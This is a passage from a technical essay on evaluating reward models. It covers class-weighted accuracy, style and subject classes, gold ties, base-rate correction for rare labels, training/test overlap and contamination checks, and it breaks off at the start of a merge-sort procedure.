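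Whether this correction helps depends on the population. If the better response is the more elaborate one in 60% of pairs and the plainer one in 40%, these figures give an overall accuracy of 73.0% without the correction and 67.8% with it. If the shares are reversed, they give 65.3% and 71.9%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet found a similar trade-off when they retrained a Gemma model, giving more weight to training pairs that they expected to improve hard accuracy. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and the average by 0.4. They chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the hard result is not an independent test either.

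Results for each style level should be reported separately. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports RM-Bench accuracy by domain, averaged over the three style levels, so readers cannot see whether a gain at one level offsets a loss at another.

Class accuracies from one benchmark may not apply to another, even when the classes are defined similarly. Shinoda and colleagues also divided RewardBench by whether the preferred response was longer. FsfairX scored 95.1% when it was and 77.9% when it was not. The length correction lowered accuracy on the first class by only 1.7 points, compared with almost 29 on RM-Bench's easy pairs. A larger reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 96.7% and 95.7% on the two RewardBench classes, but 92.8% on RM-Bench's easy pairs and 52.4% on its hard ones. Style therefore affects this model strongly, despite the 95.7%. Many of the shorter preferred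 responses in RewardBench are probably easy to recognize for reasons other than length, such as being refusals of harmful requests.

To assign pairs to style classes, the evaluator can count tokens, paragraph breaks, bold passages or list items and compare the counts. A band for "similar length", perhaps within 10%, makes sense because a difference of three words means little. A program can measure the length difference in every pair of a population with very little compute. Finding out how often the longer response is better requires gold labels, so the weights of classes that depend on this have to come from a labelled sample.

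Some classes will be tiny. Shinoda and colleagues report results for pairs whose preferred response has less bold text, and every score is either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests the class has only about three pairs. Other classes may have a hidden cue that matches the gold label. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred response often puts its result in a box while the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could do well on such pairs without checking any mathematics.

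### Subject

The prompt determines a pair's subject, so all pairs from one prompt fall into the same class. An evaluator can assign subjects with a topic classifier and check a sample by hand. Accuracy differs between subjects partly because some errors are easier to notice. On RM-Bench, the 2024 Skywork model got 95.7% of safety pairs right, where one response refuses and the other complies, compared with 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code.

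The mix of these classes can also change which real model ranks higher. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward averaged 69.5% on RM-Bench, slightly below Skywork's 70.1%, and scored 59.4% in code. For a hypothetical population with 70% code, 20% mathematics and 10% chat, the published domain scores give Nemotron 60.7% and Skywork 57.2%. Skywork's lead in the RM-Bench average came from safety, and this population has no safety pairs.

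Weighting probably explains most of the difference between two papers' results for the same model on the same benchmark. FsfairX averages 67.0% on RM-Bench in Liu and colleagues' tests, which weight the four domains equally, and 71.3% in Shinoda and colleagues' tests. Weighting every prompt equally would raise Liu and colleagues' average to 70.0%, because safety has 441 prompts and chat only 129.

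The choice of training data has a large effect on accuracy in individual domains. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two preference datasets. Their best model trained on the Tulu data scored 74.3% in factuality and 71.3% in Focus, the domain with off-topic responses. Their best model trained on the Skywork data scored 62.9% in factuality and 93.7% in Focus. Their overall averages differ by only 3.2 points, at 63.5% for the Tulu-trained model and 66.7% for the Skywork-trained model. The Tulu-trained model is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to catch false statements, despite its lower average.

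### Same or different generators

Two responses from different generators usually differ more in quality and style than two from the same one, so these pairs tend to be easier. A reward model may also score a response higher because it has the style of a strong language model, regardless of its content. Liu and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks for this reason and used one generator for both responses in most of their domains.

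A pool with $g$ generators and $k$ responses from each has $gk$ responses, and the share of pairs from the same generator is

$$\frac{g\cdot k(k-1)/2}{gk(gk-1)/2}=\frac{k-1}{gk-1}.$$

If four generators each produce eight responses to a prompt, 7/31 of the pairs, or about 23%, compare two responses from the same generator. In a best-of-N system with one generator, all pairs do. Accuracy over every pair in the mixed pool therefore depends mostly on comparisons between generators, which such a system never makes.

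A reward model can also favour responses from the family of language models it was built on. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and compared how different groups of reward models ranked them. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other groups did. Differences in response quality could not explain this, because all groups ranked the same responses. The pattern remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data.

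A reward model's preference for responses from a related generator raises its accuracy when that generator produced the better response and lowers it when that generator produced the worse one. The two effects may cancel in the overall accuracy. To detect them, the evaluator needs to record which generator produced each response and separate the pairs into those from a single generator, those from two generators unrelated to the reward model, and those from one related and one unrelated generator. The last group should be split again by whether the related generator's response has the better gold label.

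### Gold ties

If an evaluation counts a gold tie as correct only when the model also predicts a tie, a model that almost never predicts ties can reach an accuracy of at most about $1-t$, where $t$ is the share of gold ties in the population.

Gold ties often make up a large share of pairs. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, two responses are both correct or both incorrect with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. This probability is lowest, at 50%, when $p$ is 0.5, and it reaches 82% when $p$ is 0.9. For problems with checkable answers, gold ties can therefore be the most common class in the population. With human judgements, the evaluator can identify ties from explicit tie votes or by treating average ratings within a set distance as equal.

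Leaving gold ties out of pairwise accuracy avoids the artificial limit, but it also leaves out arbitrary preferences between equally good responses. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests for these with 102 prompts. Suppose a model scores "red" at 5.0, "green" at 3.0 and "blue" at 2.0 as colours of the rainbow, and "brown" at 1.8. It ranks every valid answer above the invalid one, but the valid answers are spread over 3.0 points, while "blue" is only 0.2 above "brown". In reinforcement learning, this model would push the language model towards "red" much harder than away from "brown". The domain's score isn't an ordinary pairwise accuracy, because it also depends on whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among valid ones.

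Results on the Ties domain differ from those on the rest of the benchmark. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model used as a judge, scored 90.6 on Ties and 80.5 on average, whereas the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2 on Ties and 84.1 on average. The Qwen3-8B version scored 72.9 on Ties. LMUnit might be the better choice for an application with many equally valid answers, despite its lower average.

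### A rare label among billions of pairs

When a preference classifier can also answer "tie", another problem is that the reliability of that answer depends on how common ties are. An experiment outside reward modelling gives a sense of how large this effect can be when a label is very rare. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) studied models that decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates. The usual dataset for this task is roughly balanced, and its non-duplicates were selected partly for being on similar topics. A real search for duplicates has to consider every pair of questions, almost none of which are duplicates.

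Mussmann and colleagues therefore built a test population from all 8.5 billion pairs of their test questions, of which 43,413, or about one in 196,000, are duplicates. They measured precision, the share of predicted duplicates that are real, and recall, the share of real duplicates that the model finds. F1, the measure they used on the balanced set, is the harmonic mean of the two. Scoring every non-duplicate would have taken too long, so they estimated the number of false alarms from a sample.

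| Model | F1 on balanced pairs | Precision on all pairs, at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.2% | 2.5% |
| XLNet | 77.9% | 1.7% |
| BERT | 77.3% | 3.0% |
| ALBERT | 73.0% | 3.5% |

The two columns report different measures, so they can't be directly subtracted. But an F1 of 73.0% requires a precision of at least about 57%, so ALBERT's precision fell from at least that level on balanced pairs to 3.5% on all pairs. Of the four models, ALBERT scored lowest on balanced pairs but had the highest precision on all pairs at this level of recall.

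At 20% recall, ALBERT finds about 8,700 duplicates. Its precision is 3.5%, so it also raises about 240,000 false alarms, or only 28 per million non-duplicates. Its accuracy over all pairs would be about 99.997%. A program that always answered "not a duplicate" would score higher, at 99.9995%, without finding any duplicates. Overall accuracy is useless here because non-duplicates determine almost all of it.

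Missing labels explain only a small part of the low precision that Mussmann and colleagues measured. They counted two questions as duplicates only if the original labels connected them, directly or through other duplicates, and assumed that every other pair was a non-duplicate. They checked this assumption by hand for their best model of this kind on a separate development set, where its estimated precision was 8.2%. Of 50 apparent false alarms among similar-looking pairs, 72% were real errors, as were 92% of 50 among the remaining pairs. Correcting for the missing labels raised the estimated precision to 9.5%.

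The missing labels mattered more for a better model. Another model, trained on pairs chosen for their difficulty, had an estimated precision of 55.1%. Only 32% of its checked false alarms among similar pairs were real errors, and the corrected estimate was 79.3%. When a label is rare and the model is good, a few errors in the gold labels can account for a large share of the model's apparent mistakes, so the evaluator should check those mistakes by hand.

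Some of the false alarms involved pairs that a person would find easy. One model confidently matched a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about a "puberty problem". The balanced training data contained few unrelated questions, and the models had not learned to reject them. An evaluator should therefore measure a model's accuracy on pairs that look obvious instead of assuming it is high.

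### Correcting precision for the base rate

The base rate $\pi$ of a label is its share of the population. Let $R$ be the classifier's recall for that label and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of other pairs that it wrongly gives the label. A share $\pi R$ of all pairs then receives the label correctly and a share $(1-\pi)f$ incorrectly, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}.$$

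Suppose a preference classifier labels 80% of gold ties and 10% of other pairs as ties (invented numbers). On a test set in which half the pairs are ties, its precision for "tie" is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If only 5% of the pairs in the population are ties, the precision falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. If 82% are ties, as with a generator that answers 90% of problems correctly, the precision is 97%.

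An evaluator who knows only the precision $P_0$ on a test set with base rate $\pi_0$ can convert it to the precision $P$ at base rate $\pi$ by using odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

In the example, the test odds are 8 to 1, and the odds of a tie fall from 1 to 1 in the test set to 1 to 19 in the population. The converted odds are therefore 8 to 19, which again gives about 30%. This conversion assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both. They may not be, because the non-ties in the test set can be closer or clearer than those in the population. In that case, both rates need to be estimated by class.

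Ordinary two-way preference accuracy does not have this problem. If the two responses appear in random order and one is always better, "first is better" and "second is better" are each correct half the time, no matter how the evaluator chose the pairs. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ whether the better response comes first or second, its precision is $0.5a/(0.5a+0.5(1-a))=a$ for both answers.

The results on duplicate questions therefore give no reason to expect a reward model with 80% accuracy on a benchmark to fall to 3.5% in use. Its accuracy may still fall a long way if the population has more close pairs, or more pairs with a misleading style, than the benchmark does. The weighted sum of the class accuracies describes that fall, and overall accuracy cannot drop below the accuracy of the worst class in the population. The base-rate correction is for gold ties and for rare labels such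 as "both responses are unsafe".

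## Separating pairs by what the model saw in training

A random split of labelled pairs into training and test sets puts no pair in both, but the model may still train on one or both responses from a test pair, because a response can belong to several pairs. It may also train on the same prompt, or on many other responses from the same generators. These are all forms of training overlap, which can let a model order a test pair correctly without judging the quality of its responses.

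### The study of protein pairs

*A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions* (Park and Marcotte, 2012) describes this problem for programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Its example has nine proteins, which form 36 pairs. A program trains on eight of these pairs, four that interact and four that don't, and then predicts the other 28. Park and Marcotte sorted the 28 test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their proteins appeared in the training set. If the eight training pairs contained six of the nine proteins, the three classes would have 7, 18 and 3 test pairs.

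They then tested seven prediction methods (four support vector machines, a random forest and two heuristics) on large sets of yeast and human proteins. The performance of all seven differed significantly between the classes. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports that, on human proteins, one of the support vector machines had an AUROC of 0.85 when both proteins were in the training set, 0.60 when one was and 0.58 when neither was. The AUROC is the probability that a random interacting pair gets a higher score than a random non-interacting pair, so 0.5 is chance. Five methods compared in *SPRINT* on the same data show the same decline from class to class.

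Ordinary cross-validation hides this decline. When Park and Marcotte split their data at random, more than 99% of the test pairs had both proteins in the training set. Humans have 21,946 protein-coding genes, so the full population contains 240,802,485 possible protein pairs. Both proteins have well-documented interactions in only 19.2% of these pairs, one does in 49.2%, and neither does in 31.6%.

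These shares follow from the number of known proteins. If a share $q$ of all proteins is known, the three classes make up about $q^2$, $2q(1-q)$ and $(1-q)^2$ of the pairs, and $q$ = 0.438 reproduces the three figures. The share of pairs with two known proteins falls quickly as $q$ gets smaller, to only 1% if a tenth of the proteins are known.

Suppose a method is 90% accurate when it has seen both proteins, 75% when it has seen one and 60% when it has seen neither (invented numbers). Its accuracy would be about 90% on a random test set. On the population of human protein pairs, it would be 0.192 × 90 + 0.492 × 75 + 0.316 × 60 = 73.1%.

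Park and Marcotte concede that a random test set may be fine for a user who only needs predictions for pairs of known proteins, as long as the publication states this limit. For general-purpose methods, they want a separate result for each class. They note that the number of classes depends on the task. Predicting whether a drug binds to a protein requires four, because the training set may contain both, only the drug, only the protein or neither.

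### Overlap classes for response pairs

The classes below adapt Park and Marcotte's scheme, since they did not study language models. A response pair includes a prompt and two responses, and the model may have been trained on other responses from the generator of either one.

| Class | What the training pairs contain | Where such pairs occur in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses seen | The prompt and both responses, but not this comparison | Filling in missing labels in a partly labelled pool |
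| One response seen | The prompt and one of the responses | Comparing a new response with a labelled one |
| Only the prompt seen | The prompt, with other responses | Reinforcement learning on the reward model's own training prompts |
| New prompt, known generators | Other responses from both generators | Best-of-N selection with a generator from the training data |
| New prompt, new generators | Nothing from either generator | Judging newly released language models |

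The evaluator should remove any comparison that was itself in the training set. Pairs with one generator seen in training and one new generator should form their own class, since a model may score a response higher because its style is familiar or lower because it is unfamiliar. Pairs in which only the prompt was seen in training can also be split by whether their generators were seen. Short standard refusals appear word for word under many different prompts, so a model may have seen such a response in training even when the prompt is new.

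Suppose people have compared all six pairs among four responses, A, B, C and D, and the evaluator holds out a random 10% of all pairs in the dataset. If A–B is held out, the training set still contains A unless A–C and A–D are also held out, which has a probability of 1%. The same applies to B, so the model has seen both responses in about 98% (0.99²) of the test pairs. Park and Marcotte found a similar figure for proteins.

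Suppose the evaluator wants a result for a full pool of 32 responses, four of which are in the training set. Only 6 of the 496 pairs (1.2%) have two seen responses. Another 4 × 28 = 112 pairs (22.6%) have one, and 28 × 27/2 = 378 pairs (76.2%) have none. With the same invented accuracies of 90%, 75% and 60%, accuracy would be almost 90% on the random test set but 63.8% over the full pool.

This problem is serious when a dataset has several responses to each prompt, as UltraFeedback does with its four, and the evaluator splits the data by pair. If each prompt appears in only one pair, a random split gives a test set containing only prompts the model didn't see in training.

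### How overlap replaces judgement

Some proteins appear mostly in the interacting pairs of a training set and others mostly in the non-interacting ones. A program can learn which proteins usually interact and predict new pairs of these proteins from that alone. Park and Marcotte attribute part of the difference between their classes to this, and they built a second version of their data to suppress it. With the new human data, the support vector machine's cross-validation score fell from 0.85 to 0.59, while its score for pairs of unknown proteins hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.57. Nearly three quarters of this method's margin over chance on known proteins seems to have come from learning which proteins usually interact.

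The same thing can happen with responses, and in a simple case it is possible to calculate how far it goes. Suppose people rank $n$ responses to a prompt without ties or contradictions, and the evaluator holds out one pair from the ranking. A program memorizes all the other comparisons but never reads a response. If a third response lies between the two in the ranking, the program can deduce which is better, because A beats C and C beats B. If the two are neighbours in the ranking, it has to guess. There are $n-1$ pairs of neighbours among $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/n$, so the program's expected accuracy is

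$$1-\frac12\cdot\frac2n = 1-\frac1n.$$

That is 75% with four responses and 89% with nine. On new prompts, the program would be right half the time. Real labels contain contradictions, which lower these figures, but a reward model can benefit just by learning one score per response that fits the comparisons it has seen, without making any deductions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports memorization of this kind in the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model tuned to follow instructions. People ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI's researchers first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Each of the $K$ responses to a prompt could then contribute to $K-1$ separate updates, and the model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Putting all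 comparisons from one prompt into the same training step solved this and clearly improved validation accuracy and loss. It also required less computation, because the model processed each response once instead of $K-1$ times.

Batching by prompt reduces memorization, but splitting by pair is still unsafe because the responses in the test pairs also appear in the training set.

### Recognizing the generator

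Splitting the data by prompt prevents the reward model from relying on responses it memorized, but the model can still recognize which generator wrote a response. Suppose one generator in the training data is much stronger than another and wins, say, 85% of their comparisons. A reward model that has learned to tell their styles apart can order 85% of their pairs correctly on new prompts by always preferring the stronger generator. Telling those two styles apart doesn't help it order pairs from two generators that weren't in the training data.

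Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, analyse a closely related shortcut. V0 predicts whether a language model will answer a prompt correctly before the language model has written anything. It receives the prompt $X$ and a record $C$ of the language model's results on earlier prompts. The information that these two inputs carry about success, $Y$, splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;X,C)=I(Y;C)+I(Y;X\mid C).$$

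The term $I(Y;C)$ is the information about $Y$ in the record alone, and $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is the information the prompt adds. Zhang and colleagues prove that if language models differ in their success rates, a predictor can reduce its training loss by judging only the language model's strength and ignoring the prompt. For example, if half the data comes from a language model that succeeds 80% of the time and half from one that succeeds 20% of the time, this predictor is right in 80% of cases. Its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that always assigns a 50% chance of success.

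To counter this, Zhang and colleagues also train V0 to rank two prompts for the same language model, so that the language model's general strength affects both scores equally and cancels out. V0 never sees a response, so its results are not direct evidence about reward models, but the same incentive exists wherever some generators win more often than others. The corresponding remedy is to train and test on pairs where both responses come from the same generator, so that a constant bonus for its style also cancels.

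Length and formatting can act as shortcuts in the same way. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *RRM* that ordinary training on pairs of responses to one prompt does not teach reward models to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from such artifacts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) divides a reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt. An evaluator could check for the first part with little extra work by scoring the same test pairs again under unrelated prompts. If accuracy barely falls, the model is mostly using properties of the responses. That would be a fault on pairs where the prompt should decide which response is better, such as correct answers to slightly different questions. It isn't always a fault on other pairs, since a badly garbled answer is worse under any prompt.

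It can also be hard to tell which generators are new, because developers often train language models on text from other language models, and a new model can inherit the style of a known one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects language models used as judges in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students against each other. Most judges favoured the student trained on their own answers.

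The researchers express this bias as a percentage. If each of two evenly matched students wins 68.5% of comparisons under its own teacher and 31.5% under the other's, the score is 37%. In their main experiment, the highest score was 37.1%, for GPT-4o and Gemini with students built on Qwen-2.5-14B. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were between −1.5% and 2.3%, so the effect depends strongly on the pair of judges. The judges were general language models, not trained reward models, but it still seems wise to count a generator as new only if it comes from a different model family than those in the training data and, as far as anyone knows, did not learn from their responses.

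### A leak in a published result

A recent correction to a preprint shows how misleading a wrong split can be. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studied whether a language model's internal states reveal which of two replies people preferred. Kirin left the language model unchanged and trained small linear classifiers, called probes, on its internal states for pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. One probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time in the first version of the preprint, but only 61.5% in the third version, dated November 2026.

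The original probe was trained on the difference between the internal states for the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the preferred reply minus the rejected one and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had split the rows at random, so many test rows had their reversed copies in the training set. If this type of probe classifies one row correctly, it is guaranteed to classify the reversed copy correctly too. This overlap was worse than in any of the classes above, because the probe had effectively trained on the test comparison itself.

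The leak probably does not explain the whole 23-point drop. The 84.5% result came from only 1,000 examples, whereas the new probe was trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on 8,000 others. Kirin also corrected a fault in how the probes' inputs were shortened, and a separate fault in the order of the replies had inflated another result. The corrected probe scores 60.6% when its input is all the available internal states instead of only the last set.

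A second probe, which labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, failed in the opposite direction. It scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set with the opposite label. Both replies follow the same conversation, so the probe tended to repeat the label it had learned for that conversation, which was wrong. When the data was split so that both replies from a pair stayed together, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. Kirin originally treated the low score as an important finding about how language models store preferences, but has now withdrawn that conclusion.

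This study has a single author and covers one family of small language models and one dataset. It demonstrates the mechanism well, since the leak follows arithmetically from the mirrored rows, but it doesn't show how much a similar mistake would inflate the accuracy of a full-size reward model.

### Measured drops on new prompts and generators

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement for reward models in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models. They then built four test sets, one for each combination of known or new prompts with known or new generators. The reward models were based on Llama and Qwen models, and the new generators were four small language models from other families. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the gold labels.

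For reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained in five different ways, Kendall's $\tau$ was roughly between 0.55 and 0.73 on new prompts with known generators. It was between 0.45 and 0.63 on known prompts with new generators, and in almost the same range when both were new. Without ties, a difference of 0.1 in $\tau$ corresponds to 5 percentage points of pairwise accuracy. New generators therefore seem to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and new prompts seem to have lowered it only slightly more.

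The drop may not be due to overlap alone, because the four new generators' responses could be closer in quality and therefore harder to order. For known prompts with known generators, Hong and colleagues report ordinary accuracy (between about 76% and 84%) rather than $\tau$, so we can't tell from their results how much performance drops between known prompts and new ones.

Hong and colleagues also use their four test sets to detect over-optimization during training. They define it as the point where accuracy keeps rising on the training pairs and on known prompts with known generators, but stagnates or falls on the other three sets. An evaluator who tracks only a random test set would see accuracy rise and miss the stagnation or decline on those three sets.

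New data can also change which kind of model is better. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a response by how much more probable it became when a language model was trained directly on preferences. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, both became less accurate, and the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit models trailed by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

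Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. In one experiment, they kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts but replaced the responses with ones from versions of Llama 3 8B. In another, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both. The implicit models did worse than the ordinary ones in both experiments.

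Other results can easily be mistaken for measurements of overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a fall from 72.3% to 65.69% as an example of the effect of unfamiliar responses. But the researchers in that experiment replaced words in the responses at random, so the fall measures the effect of damaged text on a reward model, not the effect of a new generator.

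Training and test pairs can also share labellers. For InstructGPT, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. If the same people label the training and test pairs, a small part of the measured accuracy may reflect their personal preferences.

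No published study appears to divide a reward model's test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the responses occurred in training. The 90%, 75% and 60% above are only illustrative, and the real differences could be much smaller. Reward models start from language models that can already process the text of the responses, whereas the protein methods used little information beyond the protein sequences. This probably makes reward models less dependent on overlap with the training data, but nobody seems to have tested it.

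### Benchmark prompts in preference data

Some public benchmarks also overlap with the datasets used to train reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) warned that some models might have trained directly on data from AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of the benchmark's sources. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues later searched three preference datasets for prompts that share runs of 7 to 13 words with RewardBench's prompts.

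| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

The 800 matches for Preference 700K are about 27% of RewardBench's prompts, and several leading reward models had trained on these datasets. Most of the matches in the Skywork data came from a part whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had written. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama's own training data included the benchmark's prompts and that Llama reproduced them, which would mean a developer can contaminate a dataset without copying from a benchmark.

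However, the matches do not seem to have raised the scores. The Skywork team removed the affected pairs from that part of the data and retrained both its reward models with the same settings. The smaller model's average RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the larger model's rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. The team suggested that the removed pairs may have expressed different preferences from those in RewardBench, but did not confirm this.

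The search compared only prompts, and the responses in the Skywork data came from Llama, not the benchmark, so most of these test pairs probably belong to the class in which the model saw only the prompt in training. The experiment suggests that this kind of overlap does little harm, at least for these two models. It provides no evidence about training on the benchmark's responses, which could do much more harm.

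Developers can also fit a benchmark that shares no text with their training data, by repeatedly adjusting that data and keeping whichever version scores best. After further filtering, the same team trained models that scored 96.8 and 95.5 but did not release them. The team wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or better reward signals.

### Making the split

The safest order is to split by prompt first and by generator second. All pairs that share a prompt go on the same side of the split, including reversed or reformatted copies. If the prompts come from real users, keeping each user's prompts together is better still, because people often ask the same thing in slightly different words. The main InstructGPT evaluation did this, using test prompts only from customers who were not in the training data.

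Splitting by generator removes more training data. If the training data has 17 generators and the evaluator holds out four, only pairs among the other 13 remain for training. That leaves 78 of 136 pairings, or 57% of the data if all pairings are equally common. The evaluator can avoid this loss by collecting new responses to the test prompts from generators outside the dataset, as Hong and colleagues did. This requires new gold labels, but the evaluator can also collect responses from the same generators to some training prompts, which covers the class with known prompts and new generators.

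The next step is to search for near-duplicates, which an exact comparison of texts would miss. Lambert describes searching for shared runs of words or shared strings of, for example, 50 characters. A search for runs of eight tokens or words found prompts from the evaluations for the language model Tülu 3 in popular open datasets. Such searches have trouble detecting altered copies, such as a mathematics problem with the same wording but different numbers.

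*Skywork-Reward-V2* removed duplicates across all its datasets, then removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with a benchmark prompt. A later search used runs as short as five and covered both responses as well as the prompt. When people checked the matches flagged in the first round, about 23% were false alarms. A strict search therefore needs manual checks, or it will discard a lot of harmless data.

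*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure with three stages:

- A program looks for shared runs of 8 and 13 words, and also compares the meaning of short overlapping passages using numerical representations of the text (embeddings).
- For each benchmark question, it keeps the 20 training examples with the highest combined score and the top two on each separate measure.
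- If the similarity in meaning is at least 0.75 or the shared wording at least 0.5, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether the example is contaminated and how severely.

This procedure examines only prompts. For a reward model, the evaluator should run the same search on the responses, since a response seen in training reveals more about a test pair than a prompt seen in training does. Standard phrases such as refusals will produce many matches and should be handled separately.

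After the split, the evaluator should count the prompts, individual responses, whole pairs (in either order) and generators that each test set shares with the training set, as Kirin recommends. The correct counts depend on the test set. For example, a test set with new prompts and known generators must share no prompts with the training set but should share generators. These counts take a few lines of code, and counting shared pairs would have immediately exposed the error in Kirin's first version.

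Even cleanly separated classes may differ in quality gap, length or subject, so a difference in results between them does not prove that overlap is the cause. To isolate the effect of overlap, the evaluator can train the same reward model twice, with and without the overlapping prompts or generators, and test both versions on the same pairs. The Skywork team's retraining was an experiment of this kind. The training sets should be the same size, because a model trained on less data may do worse for that reason alone.

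Evaluators who test someone else's reward model often cannot see its training pairs. They can search the public datasets that the developer names, but not private ones, and the underlying language model's pretraining text is usually secret too. In that case, the best option is to write new prompts after the reward model's release and collect responses from generators released later still. Evaluators should mark pairs from older public sources "overlap unknown" and keep them separate from the classes for new prompts.

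## Scoring every pair

Scoring every pair in a population requires the model's preference and a gold label for each pair, and one can take far more work to obtain than the other. In the illustration with 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, a reward model needs only 32 runs per prompt, because 32 scores determine the preference in all 496 pairs. A preference classifier that processes each pair in both orders needs 2 × 496 = 992 runs per prompt. Over the whole population, the reward model needs 32,000 runs and the classifier needs 992,000. The classifier's runs are also longer, since each one includes two responses. It processes every response 62 times (against 31 others, in both orders), while the reward model processes it once.

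In the checkable part of PPE, a reward model can order all 1,267,280 pairs with 81,760 runs, one per response, but a classifier would need more than 2.5 million runs.

When people provide the gold labels, labelling usually costs more than running the reward model. In the illustration, the reward model still needs only 32,000 runs, but people would have to make 496,000 comparisons to label the pairs one at a time. Labels for single responses are often enough, but an evaluator who needs a separate human judgement for every pair will have to work with a sample.

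### Turning response labels into pair labels

If a program can check the answers, checking each of a prompt's 32 responses once is enough to label all 496 pairs. Suppose 20 responses are correct and 12 are incorrect. Then 20 × 12 = 240 pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response, and the other 256 are gold ties: 190 pairs of correct responses and 66 pairs of incorrect ones. A classifier only has to compare the 240 pairs that aren't ties. Running it on each pair in each order takes 480 runs instead of 992.

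The simplest option is to leave the 256 ties out of the accuracy and report their number. If the intended use depends on differences between correct responses, such as how clear a proof is, people can rate the 20 correct responses, which would order many of their 190 pairs. For code, the share of unit tests passed can order some of the 66 pairs of incorrect responses. If the responses are equally good, the evaluator can compare the average score difference in the tied pairs with that in the ordered pairs, much as the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 does.

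Giving the ties a random order would be a mistake. Any model would get about half of the 256 ties right, so a model with 90% accuracy on the 240 ordered pairs would have an accuracy of only about 69% on all 496 pairs, (216 + 128)/496.

If a faulty test marks one of the 12 incorrect responses as correct, all 31 pairs that contain it get the wrong label. Twenty ordered pairs become ties, and 11 ties become ordered pairs.

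Absolute ratings order every pair whose two ratings differ. On a five-point scale, at least 87 of the 496 pairs will tie, even if the rater spreads the ratings as evenly as possible. Different people may also rate by different standards. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of jazz fans who only ever award four or five stars, and classical critics who use the whole scale and rarely award five. It is therefore safest for the same people to rate all the responses to a prompt.

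A full ranking of the responses gives a label for every pair. A person can rank 32 responses by sorting them with at most 129 comparisons, because the labels for the remaining pairs follow from those comparisons. However, one mistaken comparison can put wrong labels on pairs that nobody compared.

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese reward models, used overlapping comparisons, which make such mistakes easier to detect. Each prompt had five responses, and annotators compared them in five groups of three. Each group supplies three pairs, so the annotators made 15 judgements about 10 pairs, and some of the judgements contradicted each other. A program then searched for cycles of contradictory judgements, merged the responses in each cycle into one rank and repeated the search until no cycles remained.

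The benchmark's 1,146 prompts from public datasets could supply 11,460 pairs, of which 7,838 (68%) ended up with an order. This method avoids choosing arbitrarily between contradictory judgements, but one careless judgement can turn a clear difference into a tie.

### Counting correct pairs by sorting

With a full ranking and a score for each response, a program can compare all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs directly. It can also get the same count by sorting, in time proportional to $n\log n$. The method is merge sort with a running count of errors:

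1. List the responses from best to worst according to the gold ranking.
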